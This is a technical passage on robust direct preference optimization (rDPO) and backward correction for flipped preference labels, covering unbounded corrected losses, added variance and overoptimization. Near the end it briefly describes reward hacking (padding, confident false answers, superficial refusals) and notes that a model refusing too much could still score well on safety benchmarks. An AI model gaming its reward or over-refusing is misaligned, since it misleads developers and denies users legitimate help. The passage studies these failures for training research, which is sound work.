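DPO's loss has no finite minimum on a memorized pair either, but its slope shrinks as the margin grows. If each training step changes the margin by 0.1 times the slope, DPO raises it from 0 to 4.6 after 1,000 steps and to 6.9 after 10,000. Under rDPO with ε̂ = 0.2, the margin reaches about 35 after 1,000 steps and about 335 after 10,000, so stopping early is much more important for rDPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs in their film review experiment, for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each. That is 1.6 passes through the data, which leaves little time to memorize individual labels.

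The published guarantees rule out this divergence by assumption. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and the logistic loss is bounded only if the margins are. They cap the size of the weights in their analysis of linear classifiers, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues cap both the weights and the outputs of the language model. With such caps, which ordinary DPO training lacks, the corrected loss has a minimum, though it may lie at the cap. Raising the cap weakens the guarantee, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the slope of σ at the largest margin allowed. Allowing margins of 5 instead of 2 makes the bound about 16 times looser.

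In early experiments with deep networks, backward correction sometimes lowered accuracy. In Patrini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, correction with the true error rates lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.8% at 20% noise but raised it from 17.1% to 36.8% at 60% noise. They ran each of these experiments only once. On their film reviews, with 40% of the labels in one class flipped, backward correction raised a small network's accuracy from 58.1% to 82.1%.

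Patrini and colleagues suspected that the matrix inverse caused numerical problems, or that a change in the loss made it harder to optimize. Later work points to the loss's missing lower bound. *SIGUA* (2018) attributes overfitting under backward correction to flexible networks driving the estimated risk below zero. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) describes the same link in several related problems with incomplete or unreliable training labels. Both papers discuss keeping the estimate nonnegative as a remedy.

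### Assuming the wrong flip rate

If the true flip rate is ε and the developer assumes ε̂, the corrected loss no longer averages to the clean loss. For a true margin of z, the average is

log(1 + e^(−z)) + z·(ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂)

If the estimated noise rate ε̂ is too low, the corrected loss still penalizes large margins, and if it is too high, the loss rewards them. For example, if careful annotators would all choose the same response and the true noise rate ε is 0.2, setting ε̂ = 0.1 gives a best margin of 1.95, which is too small but closer to the truth than the 1.39 from uncorrected training. With ε̂ = 0.3, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, by about 0.25 per unit once the margin is large, so it has no minimum. More data can't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

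When preferences are less definite, ε̂ can be somewhat higher than ε and the loss will still have a minimum. If 90% of careful annotators prefer one response, 74% of the recorded labels match that preference at ε = 0.2, so a minimum exists for any ε̂ below 0.26. If 99% prefer it, ε̂ must be below 0.206. A dataset contains both kinds of pair, so ε̂ must be below the limit for the clearest preferences that the model can single out. An estimate of ε that is right on average will be too high about half the time, so there is good reason to choose a value from the lower part of its confidence interval.

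Wei and colleagues ran a test that shows the difference between the two errors. They trained a classifier on a small two-class dataset called Waveform, flipped known shares of the labels, and varied the smoothing rate. Converting their smoothing rates to assumed flip rates gives these average losses:

| Assumed rate ε̂ | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
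| 0.1 | −37 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −333 | −28 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | −97 | −61,893 | −95 | 0.19 |

With the correct rate, the loss is between 0.19 and 0.22, close to the 0.18 for clean labels. It is somewhat higher when the rate is too low, and far below zero when the rate is only ten percentage points too high. The exact size of the negative values means little, because a loss without a minimum keeps falling until training stops. The finite loss at the correct rate fits the condition for a minimum, because a clean loss of 0.18 suggests that the two classes overlap, in which case even the best classifier misclassifies some correctly labeled examples.

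A falling loss doesn't always mean worse classification. On another small dataset, Splice, with 20% of the labels flipped, Wei and colleagues measured 92.6% test accuracy without correction and 93.9% with a smoothing rate equivalent to ε̂ = 0.44. On clean labels, the same setting lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 94.3%. When Natarajan and colleagues shifted their assumed rates by up to 0.4 on six small datasets, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates.

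If the weights of a simple model grow without bound in a direction that separates the classes well, the margins grow too but keep the correct signs, so accuracy doesn't suffer. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' tests, a classifier of points in a plane reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. A language model trained with DPO is different because its margins determine how often it produces each response. It also has enough parameters for its weights to grow without bound in directions that fit individual flipped labels.

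Recent comparisons avoid the problem of a wrong noise rate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* both use rDPO as a baseline and set its ε to the share of labels flipped in the experiments. Their results therefore show how rDPO performs under favourable conditions.

### The right rate on a finite sample

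Even correcting with the true flip rate doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the share of flipped labels varies by chance between datasets. Suppose preferences are definite, the true flip rate ε and its estimate ε̂ are both 0.2, and a developer has 100 labels for comparisons that the model must score alike. On average, 20 labels are flipped. If 19 or fewer are flipped, more than 80% of the labels agree and the corrected loss has no lower bound. Under the binomial distribution, this happens in about 46% of datasets. In another 10%, exactly 20 labels are flipped, and the loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Only the remaining 44% have a minimum, and its position varies widely with the number of flips. The best margin is 4.08 with 21 flips and 2.40 with 25.

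Collecting more labels barely changes these odds when preferences are definite. With 10,000 labels, the loss is still unbounded below in almost half of all datasets, though it falls more slowly. If the number of flips is one standard deviation below its average, the loss eventually drops by 0.067 per unit of margin with 100 labels and by 0.0067 with 10,000.

Dividing the labels among several groups makes an unbounded loss more likely, because the whole loss is unbounded if any one group's loss is. With ten independent groups of 100 labels, and a model flexible enough to give each group its own margin, the probability is 99.8%.

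Extra labels help more when some careful annotators would disagree. If 95% of careful annotators prefer the same response, the probability of an unbounded loss is about 20% with 100 labels and 1% with 1,000. But a dataset of a few thousand pairs rarely contains 1,000 comparisons that a large language model has to score alike.

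## The variance that correction adds, and when it is worth paying

A corrected loss equals the clean loss only on average. On any one dataset it comes out too high or too low, depending on how many labels happen to be flipped and how large the margins on those pairs are. On a small dataset, this random error can do more harm than the bias that the correction removes.

### What one flip does to the loss

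Take a pair on which the model gives the truly better response a margin of z. The corrected loss is L̃(z) if the recorded label is correct and L̃(−z) if it is flipped, so a flip changes the loss by

L̃(−z) − L̃(z) = [L(−z) − L(z)] / (1 − 2ε) = z / (1 − 2ε)

The last step uses L(−z) = z + L(z). A quantity that takes two values, with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, has a variance of ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap between them:

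variance = ε(1 − ε)·z² / (1 − 2ε)²

At ε = 0.2 and z = 5, the corrected loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of 3.3. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the standard error to 0.33, but the clean loss is only 0.0067. Reducing the standard error to the size of the clean loss would take about 250,000 pairs.

For the ordinary logistic loss the gap is z, so correction multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. Correction is still worthwhile for measuring a finished model's loss on held-out pairs, because the ordinary loss is too high by εz, or 1.0 in this example. If every pair has the same margin, the corrected loss has the smaller mean squared error with more than 7 pairs at ε = 0.2, or more than 36 at ε = 0.4, whatever that margin is.

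Training is harder because it depends on the slope of the loss. Averaged over flips, the slope with respect to the true margin z has size 1/(1 + e^z), the same as on clean labels, but its variance is ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² at every margin. At ε = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.67. When training starts, the average slope is 0.5, and a batch of 16 pairs estimates it with a standard error of 0.17, so most steps go in the right direction. At a margin of 5, the average slope is only 0.0067, and reducing the standard error to that size takes about 10,000 pairs. Further passes through the data don't average this noise away, because the same labels are flipped in every pass.

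### Why the rDPO paper calls the variance bounded

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance of their loss by Cε(1 − ε) for some constant C, so by their account it never exceeds C/4, even as ε approaches one half. They get this bound by multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε, which removes the denominator, and by assuming that the model's scores are bounded, which limits z².

As they point out, the multiplication doesn't change which model is best. At ε = 0.4, it reduces both the standard deviation and every difference in expected loss between two models to a fifth of their former size, so telling the models apart takes as many pairs as before.

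Any network with finite weights has bounded scores on a finite set of texts, so every saved model satisfies the second assumption, but the assumption is useful only if the bound is small and fixed before training. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so even a tight limit per token allows large margins on long responses. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.2, a 300-token response gains 60, which adds 6 to the margin at β = 0.1. Standard DPO training sets no limit. The assumption is reasonable for a reward model that squashes its output into a fixed range, or for a run that stops while margins are still small.

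### What the estimation theorem promises

The main theorem in the rDPO paper bounds the distance between the trained weights and the ideal ones. Besides the Bradley-Terry model and a known flip rate, it assumes that some setting of the model's own weights, θ*, reproduces the true preferences. The weights have length at most B, and the constants α₀, α₁ and α₂ limit the size, gradient and curvature of the scores. For d weights and n pairs, the weights that minimize the rDPO loss then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

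error ≤ C/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′B · √(λ + α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B)

C and C′ are constants, λ is a small positive number the analyst chooses, and γ is the slope of σ at the largest margin allowed. The error is a distance from θ* that gives more weight to directions along which the training pairs vary more.

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second can vanish only if α₂ = 0, which means the scores are linear in the weights, as when developers train only the last layer on fixed features. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the error does not vanish for neural networks. On a small dataset, the bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. For example, with 4,096 features and 4,000 pairs, √(d/n) is about 1 before division by γ.

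The bound is more informative about the effect of the flip rate. In the linear case the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

| Flip rate ε | Noisy pairs needed per clean pair | Clean pairs that 4,000 noisy pairs replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2,560 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,440 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 640 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 160 |

A second theorem bounds the reward lost to error in the weights, provided that the reference model's responses vary in every direction that matters. In general, the bound has a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times the data. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improve the rate to n^(−1/2) for the same loss and linear scores, so halving the term takes only 4 times the data. They also note that nearly all bounds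 of this kind contain 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Raising the largest allowed margin from 2 to 5 multiplies the number of pairs the guarantee requires by about 250, far more than a flip rate of 0.4 does.

Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the data and changes a chosen share of the labels, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. If the adversary acts after the random flips, their bound on that error grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.7 at ε = 0.2. Correcting for random flips can therefore amplify other kinds of error.

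### The cost that no method avoids

Much of this added variance comes from the noisy labels rather than the corrected loss. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves lower bounds on error that hold for every learning method. The bounds depend on how reliably any method could use the data to distinguish two possible truths that call for different predictions. Symmetric flips at rate ε shrink the distance between the two label distributions by a factor of 1 − 2ε. If this argument gives a lower bound of C/√n on error with clean labels, it gives C/√((1 − 2ε)n) with noisy ones. Matching the clean bound takes 1.7 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and 5 times as many at ε = 0.4.

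Van Rooyen and Williamson's later *Learning with Corrupted Labels* (2018) compares this limit with the guarantee for backward correction. For the misclassification loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, flip rates up to 0.2 widen the gap between the guarantee and the limit by at most 3%. Backward correction is close to the limit for this loss because the loss for a wrong answer is the same however confident the model is, so the variance has no z² term.

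The known limit for Bradley-Terry preferences is stricter. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies annotators who flip their own answers at a known rate ε to protect their privacy. It proves that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the squared error of any estimator grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² as ε approaches one half. A corrected loss like rDPO's achieves the same growth. Up to a constant factor, the extra samples required in the table are therefore due to the flips themselves.

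These limits also help in deciding which labels to buy, which was van Rooyen and Williamson's purpose. If a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², a label with a 5% error rate is worth 2.25 labels with a 20% error rate. If its value is proportional to 1 − 2ε, as in their limit, it is worth 1.5 of them. On either measure, the 5% labels are better value if they cost less than 1.5 times as much.

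### The extra cost of backward correction

The constant factor can be large when pairs with very different margins share the same weights. Consider a reward with one weight, whose true value is 1, and a dataset in which half the pairs have a true margin of 1 and half a true margin of 5. For 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.2, the usual large-sample formulas give these standard errors for the weight:

| Labels and method | Standard error |
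|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.07 |
| Flipped labels, most efficient method | 0.18 |
| Flipped labels, backward correction | 0.43 |
| Flipped labels, backward correction on the 500 pairs with margin 1 | 0.18 |

Label flips alone raise the error from 0.07 to 0.18, and backward correction raises it to 0.43. Discarding the clear-cut half of the data brings the error back to 0.18. A pair with a margin of 5 provides little information about the weight because σ is almost flat there, but flipping its label changes the corrected loss by 8.3, compared with 1.7 at a margin of 1.

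Maximum likelihood with the flips built into the predicted probability is the most efficient method, and it gives clear-cut pairs very little influence. Backward correction has the advantage that its loss stays convex for linear rewards at every flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove their bound for the likelihood method only when flips are rare (below 12% if margins go up to 2).

### Bias against variance for one probability

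The trade-off is easiest to see for a single comparison with many labels. If 80% of careful annotators prefer response A and ε = 0.2, then 68% of the recorded labels favour A. The uncorrected share of labels for A has a bias of −0.12 and a variance of 0.218/n. Subtracting ε and dividing by 1 − 2ε removes the bias and raises the variance to 0.604/n. The mean squared errors are

uncorrected: 0.0144 + 0.218/n  corrected: 0.604/n

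The uncorrected estimate is better below about 27 labels. At ε = 0.4 it is better below about 103. The crossover depends even more on how strong the preference is:

| True preference for A | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,397 | 1,107 | 3,749 |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 103 |
| 95% | 8 | 10 | 45 |

Flips hardly bias a near-tie, so correcting one adds variance for almost no benefit. Strong preferences repay correction after a handful of labels.

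Partial correction can give a lower error than either full correction or none. With 27 labels, a true preference of 80% and a true flip rate of ε = 0.2, correcting as if the flip rate were 0.125 gives a mean squared error of 0.018, against 0.022 for either alternative. The best rate to assume rises toward the true one as labels accumulate, but it also depends on the true preference, which the developer is trying to learn.

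### Why a network is different

A preference dataset usually has one label per comparison, rarely 27, and the network pools that label with labels from pairs it scores similarly. Thousands of labels may bear on a common preference, such as preferring answers that address the question, while only a few bear on a preference about an obscure topic. In a single training run, the number of relevant labels can be far above the crossover for the first preference and far below it for the second, but rDPO applies the same correction to both.

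Pooling can also move the crossover. In the one-weight example, the crossover is at roughly 360 pairs according to the large-sample formulas. The calculation fails when the network memorizes a single label, because the corrected loss on that pair has no minimum.

The bias from leaving noisy labels uncorrected may even help. In *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, Lee and Barber study data whose two classes a classifier can separate perfectly, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. A small fraction of corrupted labels acts as regularization in this setting and can improve the fit. A language model that can memorize its training pairs is in a similar situation, and backward correction removes the pull toward smaller margins that flipped labels provide.

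Label noise matters less with enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulated 300,000 labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The results followed the same scaling trend as without noise, only a little less tightly. The paper's theory predicts the trend under noise only for larger numbers of comparisons.

### Methods that reduce the variance

Several recent methods reduce variance in preference learning, though mostly not the variance that comes from flips. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). They first train a second, more flexible preference model. For each pair, they subtract the loss expected under this model from the ordinary loss, then add back the average expected loss over new responses from the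 reference model. The two adjustments cancel on average if the reference model generated the original responses.

VRPO removes variance that depends on which responses are in the dataset, but it leaves the randomness in each pair's label, including flips. Ye and colleagues prove that the method helps when the reward model is too simple to express the true preferences, and that it has no benefit in large samples when the model can express them.

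On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's in about 80% of comparisons, but the gain on a summarization task was modest. Ye and colleagues had to replace the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero beyond a set margin, because the gradients exploded. The hinge loss doesn't explain the improvement, since DPO with a hinge loss won only 40 to 46% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. The explosion may have the same cause as rDPO's runaway margins. If the second model gives the recorded label probability p, subtracting the expected logistic loss under that model leaves −(1 − p)z on that pair, where z is the margin in favor of the recorded label. As in rDPO, this term rewards agreement with the label linearly.

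*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) mixes a high-variance gradient with a low-variance one to reduce the mean squared error, but the noise there comes from the reasoning steps a model samples before it answers.

Methods that combine a few careful labels with many cheap ones are closer to the problem of flipped labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) compute the DPO loss on many AI-labelled pairs and subtract an estimate of its bias. They estimate the bias on human-labelled pairs by comparing the loss under the AI's label with the loss under the human's. A developer could do the same with a noisy dataset and a few hundred relabelled pairs. This method doesn't require a known flip rate, and it allows the error rate to vary between pairs. But where the two labels disagree, the bias term is again linear in the margin,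 so a model that memorizes the relabelled pairs can lower the loss without limit.

The variance of such a correction depends mainly on the number of careful labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that, except in a special case of perfect correlation, adding cheap labels cannot bring the variance of an unbiased gradient below S/n. Here n is the number of human labels in a batch, and S measures how poorly the cheap labels predict the gradients from the human ones. Their method gives up unbiasedness and removes only a fraction a of the bias. If B is the size of the bias in the cheap labels' gradient and cheap labels are unlimited, the best fraction is

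a = B² / (B² + S/n)

With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, it is best to remove half the bias when a batch has 100 human labels and 91% of it when a batch has 1,000. With 100 labels, removing half the bias gives half the mean squared error of the best unbiased gradient. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training and report better results than earlier methods for combining the two kinds of label, including in DPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

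## How the corrected loss leads to overoptimization

In DPO, the margin measures both how well the model fits a label and how far it has moved from the reference model. A loss that rewards larger margins therefore also rewards moving further from the reference model. With a separate reward model, larger margins inflate the scores that reinforcement learning maximizes. No published experiment seems to have plotted true quality against distance from the reference model under a backward-corrected loss, so the claim that correction causes overoptimization rests mainly on these mechanisms.

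### From growing margins to a drifting model

With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 requires the two log-probability ratios to differ by 22, and a margin of 35 requires a difference of 350.

Making the preferred response more likely can produce only part of a large margin. Suppose the reference model gives a short preferred response a probability of e^(−20). A probability can't exceed one, so the response's log-ratio can rise by at most 20, which adds 2 to the margin. Any further growth has to come from making the rejected response less likely, and its log-ratio can fall without limit.

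How much the KL divergence grows depends on which answers gain probability. If the trained model always gives the short answer, which started at probability e^(−20), the divergence is 20. If it always gives a longer answer that started at e^(−300), the divergence is 300. DPO has no separate penalty to prevent this growth. It relies on the flattening slope of the logistic loss and on conflicting labels, which hold margins at finite values, and backward correction weakens both.

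The drift has the same effect as lowering β. The best policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so margins that are k times too large produce the best policy for a penalty of β/k. When 90% of careful annotators prefer a response, the correct margin is 2.2. If training increases such margins to 22, the model behaves as if the developer had set β to 0.01 instead of 0.1.

### Why both responses can become less likely

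Training on a pair always aims to widen the gap between the two responses, but it can do so while lowering the probability of both. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, w the pair's weight in the loss gradient, and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step of gradient descent on the pair has these effects:

change in log π(y⁺) = ηβw · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

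change in log π(y⁻) = ηβw · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The gap grows by ηβw‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. But if the two responses are similar, g⁺·g⁻ can exceed ‖g⁺‖², and then the preferred response becomes less likely too. With ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are proportional to −0.5 and −2.5.

The weight w multiplies both changes, so backward correction determines how long the preferred response keeps losing probability, but not whether it loses probability on a given step. At a margin of 5 and ε̂ = 0.2, each rDPO step still moves the probabilities about 50 times as far as a DPO step.

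Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement and have studied it under ordinary DPO. In a training run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the displaced probability concentrates on outputs in which the model already has high confidence, and responses that were already unlikely lose the most.

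According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's likelihood when the response's true probability of winning a comparison exceeds the probability that the model implies. At ε̂ = 0.2, backward correction in effect replaces the recorded result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with 1.33 and −0.33. The model's implied probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can never reach either target.

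*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats likelihood displacement as a form of overoptimization and attributes it to an implicit reward that isn't normalized. The loss compares only the two recorded responses, so it doesn't control how much probability goes to all the others. The paper also notes that DPO often improves a model's answers despite the displacement. A falling log-probability for preferred responses is therefore a reason to inspect the outputs, but it doesn't by itself show that they have got worse.

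### Inflated scores in a reward model

A reward model trained with the corrected loss can develop the same runaway margins. Making the scores k times too large again has the same effect as reducing the penalty from β to β/k. With β = 1, tripling the scores turns a ninefold shift in the odds between two responses into a 729-fold shift.

The KL divergence grows even faster than the scores. If the rewards r of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, weighting the responses by e^(kr/β) produces a divergence of k²s²/(2β²), where k is the factor by which the scores are inflated. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the divergence is 2 when the scores are correct and 18 when they are three times too large. A developer who reuses a β chosen for an earlier, correctly scaled reward model would then get nine times the intended divergence.

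Multiplying all scores by a common factor does not affect some algorithms. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor. The factor does affect an algorithm that uses raw scores with a fixed β.

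However, rescaling can't fix scores that have grown unevenly. The corrected loss falls without limit only along directions that too few labels contradict. If one of these directions is a preference for length, the length component of the score keeps growing while the other components stay about the same. Eventually the model ranks responses mainly by length, so best-of-N sampling and GRPO mainly favor longer responses.

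### Wrong labels and unfamiliar responses

Quality can fall because the model has learned flipped labels, or because it has found responses that the reward overrates and the dataset doesn't cover. Relabelling helps with the flipped labels, but even perfect labels provide little information about responses unlike those in the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward, as a shift in which optimization moves the policy into regions where labels are scarce and the reward has to extrapolate. Its examples include padding, confident false answers and superficial refusals.

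Backward correction worsens both problems. It pushes harder on each flipped pair than the ordinary loss does, and it enlarges the score differences that the model extrapolates. A small dataset makes the flips easier to memorize and leaves more directions, such as the preference for length, with too few labels to contradict them.

Developers can roughly tell the two problems apart with a set of carefully relabelled pairs. If accuracy on held-out pairs falls as training continues, the model is probably memorizing flips. If accuracy holds steady but judges prefer an earlier checkpoint's responses, the model is more likely exploiting the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends tracking the KL divergence, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, the reward model's calibration, and examples with extreme rewards.

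### How much optimization the data can support

The standard experiment on overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2024) added 25% label noise to the gold-model experiment and found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. None of these three papers corrected the loss for flipped labels.

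Gao and his co-authors varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its theory, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy with a KL divergence of at most K, trained on M comparisons, can raise the average true reward by no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

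Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how far comparisons carry over between prompts. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the ceiling. With 4,000 comparisons, this happens at K = 9 for p = 1, the most favourable value, and at K = 4.4 for p = 0.01. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only about 2.3. In the earlier example, tripling the scores raised the divergence from 2 to 18, which is above the threshold for either value of p.

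The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy trained for one pass on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses and measured the gold reward of best-of-N selection at many values of N. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak gold reward followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992) and log M almost as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). More data therefore raises the peak slowly, even when every label agrees with the gold model.

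These results support the claim that overoptimization begins after less optimization when the dataset is small, but they concern selection among the reference model's own responses. A policy trained by gradient descent can also produce responses that the reference model would almost never give.

### Results with corrected losses

The film review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues comes closest to showing an overoptimization curve for a corrected loss. They flipped 40% of the labels and scored the generated reviews with a sentiment classifier. DPO averaged 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000. rDPO averaged 0.99 at every checkpoint, the same as DPO on clean labels. They also trained reward models on the flipped data and optimized against them with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected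 one.

So correction helped, and continued training did no visible harm, but this test could easily have missed harm. All the training pairs concerned one simple preference, for positive reviews, and the run made fewer than two passes through them. The classifier's score also levels off near 1, so it can't distinguish a good positive review from repetitive praise, and a model that had drifted a long way could still have scored 0.99.

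Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, tested a corrected reward model on a harder task, using labels that rated single responses as good or bad. They kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped labels in the rest at rates that varied between responses. They used the clean data to estimate a pair of error rates for each response, trained the reward model with backward correction, and then used it to train two language models with GRPO.

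The corrected reward model produced safer language models on all three safety benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.794, against 0.665 with an uncorrected reward model and 0.749 with the best competing method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.696, 0.522 and 0.667. On the HelpSteer dataset, the corrected reward model explained 34% of the variance in clean test labels when it used separate rates, but only 10% when it used one rate for all responses.

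This experiment doesn't test the mechanisms described above very well either. GRPO cancels inflated scores, and early stopping limited the reward model's training. Pan and colleagues report only final safety scores, and a model that had learned to refuse too much could score well on those.

A direct test would take comparatively little work. A developer could train DPO and rDPO on the same few thousand flipped pairs, save checkpoints over many passes, and plot each checkpoint's gold reward against its KL divergence.

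### A penalty that covers both problems

Theorists have worked on methods that handle label noise and overoptimization together. They start from χPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024. It adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio u = π/π_ref. In the margin, this replaces log u with

φ(u) = u + log u

The extra term discourages raising a response far above its reference probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response stays at its reference probability. To reach a margin of 2.2 under DPO, the preferred response must become e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times as likely as under the reference model. Under χPO it must become only 20 times as likely, because φ(20) − φ(1) is about 22. But φ(u) is almost the same as log u when u is close to zero, so the margin can still grow without limit if the rejected response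 keeps losing probability.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, change the loss as well. They clip the margin z to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward, and replace the logistic loss with a squared error on the predicted probability. In terms of the flip rate, the loss for a recorded preference is

[2σ(z) − 1 − 1/(1 − 2ε)]²

The last fraction is a corrected label. Recorded labels of +1 and −1, divided by 1 − 2ε, have the same average as the clean labels. Expanding the square gives backward correction applied to the squared error, apart from a factor of four and a constant.

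The difference from rDPO is that this loss is bounded. At ε = 0.2 it always lies between 0.44 and 7.1. It still favours the largest margin on a pair with a single label, because the corrected label of 1.67 is out of reach, but its slope fades as the margin grows. These are the sizes of the slopes at ε = 0.2, before any clipping:

| Margin toward the recorded label | DPO | rDPO | SquareχPO |
|---|---|---|---|
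| −5 | 0.993 | 1.327 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 1.667 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.340 | 0.018 |

SquareχPO also gives little weight to pairs that strongly contradict the model. This limits the damage from flipped labels but can also slow the correction of a confident mistake. The slope of the SquareχPO loss is zero beyond the clipping limits.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem compares the trained policy with any chosen comparison policy π*. With random flips alone, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

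e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C · 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(log(|Π|/ζ)/n)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ζ. V is the largest implicit reward difference that any candidate policy can have, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C, the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*, measures how well the reference model covers π*. If π* picks at random from the best tenth of the reference model's responses, C is 10.

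This coverage term addresses overoptimization. The method is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover reasonably well, even if they cover other policies poorly. The known guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy that training might reach. For general model classes, the rDPO bound also includes an error that more data cannot remove, while this method's bound shrinks as 1/√n.

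The proof sets β in proportion to the estimation error, which scales with 1/((1 − 2ε)√n). Cutting the number of pairs to a quarter doubles β. A flip rate of 0.2 makes β 1.7 times as large as with clean labels, and a flip rate of 0.4 makes it 5 times as large. A developer with few, noisy labels should therefore keep the model closer to the reference, but inflated margins push it further away.

The assumptions are strong, however. The candidate policies must include the ideal one, and V must be finite, which rules out unlimited margins. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so the bound isn't useful for calculating how many pairs to collect.

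Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they had GPT-4o write 1,697 pairs of financial choices, trained GPT2-large on 85% of them, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge the results. With about 40% of the training labels flipped, SquareχPO beat the starting model in 67.0% of comparisons and χPO in 64.2%. With about 44% flipped, the win rates were 60.0% for SquareχPO and 59.8% for χPO. The test set has about 170 prompts, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

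### Why privacy theory applies to flipped labels

SquareχPO's guarantee comes from a theory of privacy. In randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, people reverse their true answer with a known probability, so that no single recorded answer reveals what they think. The probability is 1/(1 + e^s) for a privacy parameter s, so a flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to s = 1.39. The resulting data have the same distribution as preference labels with random errors at that rate, so a theorem about one applies to the other. However, the designer of a privacy system chooses the rate, whereas a developer with careless annotators has to estimate it.

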